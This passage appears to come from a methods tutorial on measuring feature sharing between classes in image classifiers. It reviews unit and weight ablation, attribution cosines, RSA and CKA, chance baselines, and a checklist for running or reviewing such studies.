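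To remove a unit, they replaced its weights with random values around the trained ones and averaged the network's probabilities over 100 draws. The contribution to the correct class was the change in the logarithm of its odds:

$$\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p} \;-\; \log_2 \frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

$p$ is the original probability and $p'$ is the averaged one. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 gives 1.17, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 gives 1.01, so the measure still registers losses when the network is nearly certain. They averaged the absolute values over more than 500 test images, using only correct predictions, and then over the classes in each task.

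In layers 2 to 5, units contributed much more equally to the two related tasks than to the two unrelated ones. In the network trained on unrelated tasks, sharing declined towards the output, except in the first layer, where there was less sharing than Scholte and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that reading text needs little from that layer except horizontal and vertical lines.

The direction of the result is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each pair of tasks had only one network, so the difference could partly reflect the random initialization. Using absolute values also counts a unit as shared if it helps one task and harms the other. The random weights had a standard deviation of 1, which is probably far larger than that of most trained weights, so the method may measure how much a noisy unit disrupts the network more than what the network loses without that unit.

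Csordás and colleagues removed individual weights instead of units. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. Training rewarded accuracy on a chosen task and penalised every weight kept, so the mask kept roughly the weights the task needed. For CIFAR-10, they learned one control mask on all ten classes and ten more masks, each without the pictures of one class. All ten used the control mask's output layer, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the earlier layers.

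In a simple convolutional network, leaving a class out of mask training reduced accuracy on that class by 40 to 60 per cent. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93 per cent accuracy, the drop was almost 100 per cent. Accuracy on the other nine classes hardly changed. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks rely heavily on weights that serve only one class. Dropout strengthened the effect in the simple network.

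After the weights specific to "airplane" were removed, the model classified airplanes as birds and ships, which often have the same blue background. Trucks and cars were closely related too, perhaps because of their tyres or the road. The worked example predicts this kind of error, since removing the roof unit leaves the automobile tied with the truck. Removing what is specific to a class shows which other classes share its remaining features, so the errors can serve as a check on the attribution matrix that doesn't use attribution.

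However, the large drops don't rule out extensive sharing. A mask trained without trucks keeps only what is needed to classify the other nine classes. Since the network no longer has to distinguish automobiles from trucks, it may recognize automobiles without some features that the intact network used for both. The mask would then delete those features, making them look exclusive to trucks.

In the addition experiment, the network used largely separate weights for the two halves of the task, although both required the same operation. Across their experiments, Csordás and colleagues found that weight sharing depended more on whether two tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether the tasks were similar. A network can therefore learn the same function twice, as in the earlier example of separate units for small and large wheels.

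Csordás and colleagues also show why the denominator matters when measuring the overlap between two sets of weights. Intersection over union divides the number of shared weights by the number in at least one of the sets. Intersection over minimum divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set. In one experiment, multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if every addition weight had also been used for multiplication, intersection over union would have been about 0.26, whereas intersection over minimum would have been 1.

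Some networks develop specialised units even without class labels. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet only to tell individual photographs apart. They identified separate groups of units that responded most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They set one group at a time to zero and used a simple classifier, trained on the network's output, to measure the change in accuracy on each of 1,000 ImageNet classes.

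This gave one list of 1,000 accuracy changes for each group of units. The lists for faces and scenes correlated at −0.21, and the average over all pairs of groups was 0.02. Different groups therefore mattered to different classes. Noise in the accuracy of single classes pulls such correlations towards zero, but would not by itself make them negative. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* likewise argues that specialisation can arise without anyone designing it.

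The design of Prince and colleagues can be adapted to compare classes. One removes each unit in turn, records the drop in each class's mean logit, and computes the cosine between two classes' lists of drops. At the penultimate layer, if removing a unit means setting it to zero, this gives exactly the ordinary attribution matrix, because each drop equals the unit's contribution. At an earlier layer, it replaces an approximate attribution with a measured effect, but requires one run over the pictures for every channel. Redundant channels would still look unimportant, so it helps to remove some whole groups of channels as well.

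A still more demanding test uses the similarity to choose new pictures before collecting the data. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, did this with macaque neurons that respond mainly to bodies. For each recording site, they fitted weights that predict its response from an image network's activities. They then multiplied each picture's activities by these weights and took the cosine between the results for two pictures, which is the attribution cosine with the same row of weights for both. From 6,857 object pictures, they picked the one most similar to the body picture that activated the site most, along with those with the highest and lowest predicted responses. They then recorded the site's responses to these pictures. They conclude that the neurons respond to visual features that some objects share with bodies.

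Their method also shows where in the pictures the similarity comes from. Unit $j$ supplies the following part of the cosine between attribution vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\beta_j = \frac{a_j\, b_j}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Lappe and colleagues trace each unit back to the pixels of both pictures and weight its map by $\beta_j$. For an automobile and a truck, the resulting maps suggest which regions to paint out to test whether the model relies on the same features for both. If both maps highlight the wheels, painting out the wheels should reduce each vehicle's margin over third classes by more than painting out an equally large patch elsewhere on the vehicle.

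### Other measures of similarity

Class-mean similarity, the cosine between two classes' mean activities, measures only shared activation. A pair of classes with similar means but dissimilar attribution vectors is a good place to look for units that the head gives little weight or weights with opposite signs for the two classes.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) usually compares two networks, or a network and a brain. For each system, the analyst computes how much its activity differs between each pair of pictures or classes. The analyst then correlates the two tables of differences. The method's main advantage is that the systems don't need corresponding units. Gupta and Dobs (2025) used RSA in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* to study how networks trained on different combinations of face and object tasks represent objects that look like faces.

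Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two layers or networks on the same pictures. Let $X$ and $Y$ be their tables of activities, with one row for each picture and one column for each unit, and subtract the mean from each column. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one layer is a rotated copy of the other. It can therefore show that two checkpoints represent the pictures in the same way even if their attribution matrices differ because of the axes. It cannot directly compare automobiles with trucks, because each row of $X$ must describe the same picture as the corresponding row of $Y$.

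A high CKA can hide a change that matters to the classifier. For example, suppose two layers each have two uncorrelated units. One unit has variance 10 and is identical in both layers, while the other has variance 1 and is unrelated between them. CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the head depends mostly on the unit with the smaller variance, the two networks could classify very differently.

| Measure | What it compares | Uses the head | Changes if the layer is rotated |
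|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution correlation | Two classes | yes | yes |
| Class-mean similarity | Two classes | no | no |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Two networks or layers | no | no |
| CKA | Two networks or layers | no | no |
| Losses after removing units | Two classes | yes | yes |

RSA has a weakness that also affects comparisons between attribution matrices. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of VGG-16 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and a second on the same pictures with one added pixel, whose position indicated the class. The second copy classified perfectly with the pixel and close to chance without it, so it had learned little else of use.

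Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels so that classes the ordinary network represented as similar also had pixels close together. On pictures with the pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was nearly as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the ordinary network's class distances. When they tested the networks on pictures without pixels, the score was low for every arrangement. In a similar experiment, a network that relied on a small added patch matched the activity of neurons in macaque visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

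Correlating the attribution matrices of two networks is a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA), with classes in place of pictures. Even if both matrices have a block of vehicles and a block of animals, one network may recognise vehicles by their wheels and the other by grey backgrounds. Dujmović and colleagues argue that such misleading matches are likely in ordinary datasets, because cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture at once, and so do airplanes and ships. Agreement with human judgements of similarity is weak evidence for the same reason. Pictures in which the candidate features don't occur together, such as vehicles on green backgrounds, give a better test.

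### Baselines

Untrained networks can produce results that look meaningful. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) studies units that respond selectively to faces in networks with random weights. Prince and colleagues' procedure labelled 14.6 per cent of the units in one layer of an untrained AlexNet as selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7 per cent after training. The untrained units' preferences did not carry over to a second set of pictures, which is a good reason to check any selection of units on new data.

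A fully untrained network is too easy a baseline to beat for attribution correlations, because its random head makes the expected cosines about zero. A network with a trained head on top of a random feature extractor is a more informative baseline. Any correlation above chance in that network comes from the images, the architecture and the fitting of the head, not from learned features.

Shuffling the unit indices gives another baseline. One keeps the automobile vector, puts the entries of the truck vector in random order, recomputes the cosine and repeats this many times. The average cosine over all orders is

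$$\frac{n\,\bar a\,\bar b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

In the worked example, the average cosine after shuffling is 0.48, which is higher than the actual cosine of 0.31. Matching units at random makes these vehicles look more alike than they are, because there are few entries and many of them are positive. Adding 508 units that contribute nothing lowers the shuffled average to 0.004, so 0.31 looks high by comparison. The shuffle should therefore include only units that are active for at least one class in the study, so that inactive units don't make the comparison too easy.

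A measure should also detect sharing that is known to exist. Csordás and colleagues edited a network by hand so that both additions used the same hidden weights, and the masks for the two additions then overlapped almost completely. They also found that networks too small for their task shared more weights, so a difference in sharing between a large and a small network may be due more to spare capacity than to the classes.

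Most of Wei and colleagues' figures average ten training runs. To compare two checkpoints from the same run, it is useful to measure the change within each run, then report the average and spread across runs. The checkpoints usually differ in accuracy too, so it helps to add one whose accuracy matches that of another. For example, Wei and colleagues' main network must have passed its final robust accuracy of 42.5 per cent on the way to its peak. Comparing a checkpoint from that moment with the last one would separate changes in sharing from changes in the number of mistakes. The two would still differ in learning rate and length of training, so the comparison would not identify the cause of any difference in sharing.

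### A checklist for running or reviewing a study

- **Definition:** Name the layer, the attribution method and its baseline, the similarity measure, the sign rule and the order of averaging. State whether the head's rows were centred.
- **Pictures:** Give the number per class, the attack settings and the share that the network classified correctly. Use the same attack settings for all networks in a comparison.
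- **Matrix:** Show the full matrix beside any total such as CAS, and divide the total by the number of pairs.
- **Stability:** Report split-half reliability for each class and the spread over several training runs.
- **Chance level:** Compare the cosines with shuffled unit indices and with a trained head on random features.
- **Matched checkpoints:** Include two checkpoints with equal accuracy if the claim concerns training.
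- **Units:** Show what activates the units that contribute most to a high cosine, separately for each class.
- **Removal:** Choose the units on one set of pictures and test them on another. Report the margins over the partner class and over third classes, with random and one-class units as controls.
- **Replacement and groups:** Repeat the removal with a second replacement value, and remove groups as well as single units.
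- **Input test:** Before claiming that two classes rely on the same pattern, alter that pattern in pictures of both classes and compare the effect with a control alteration.
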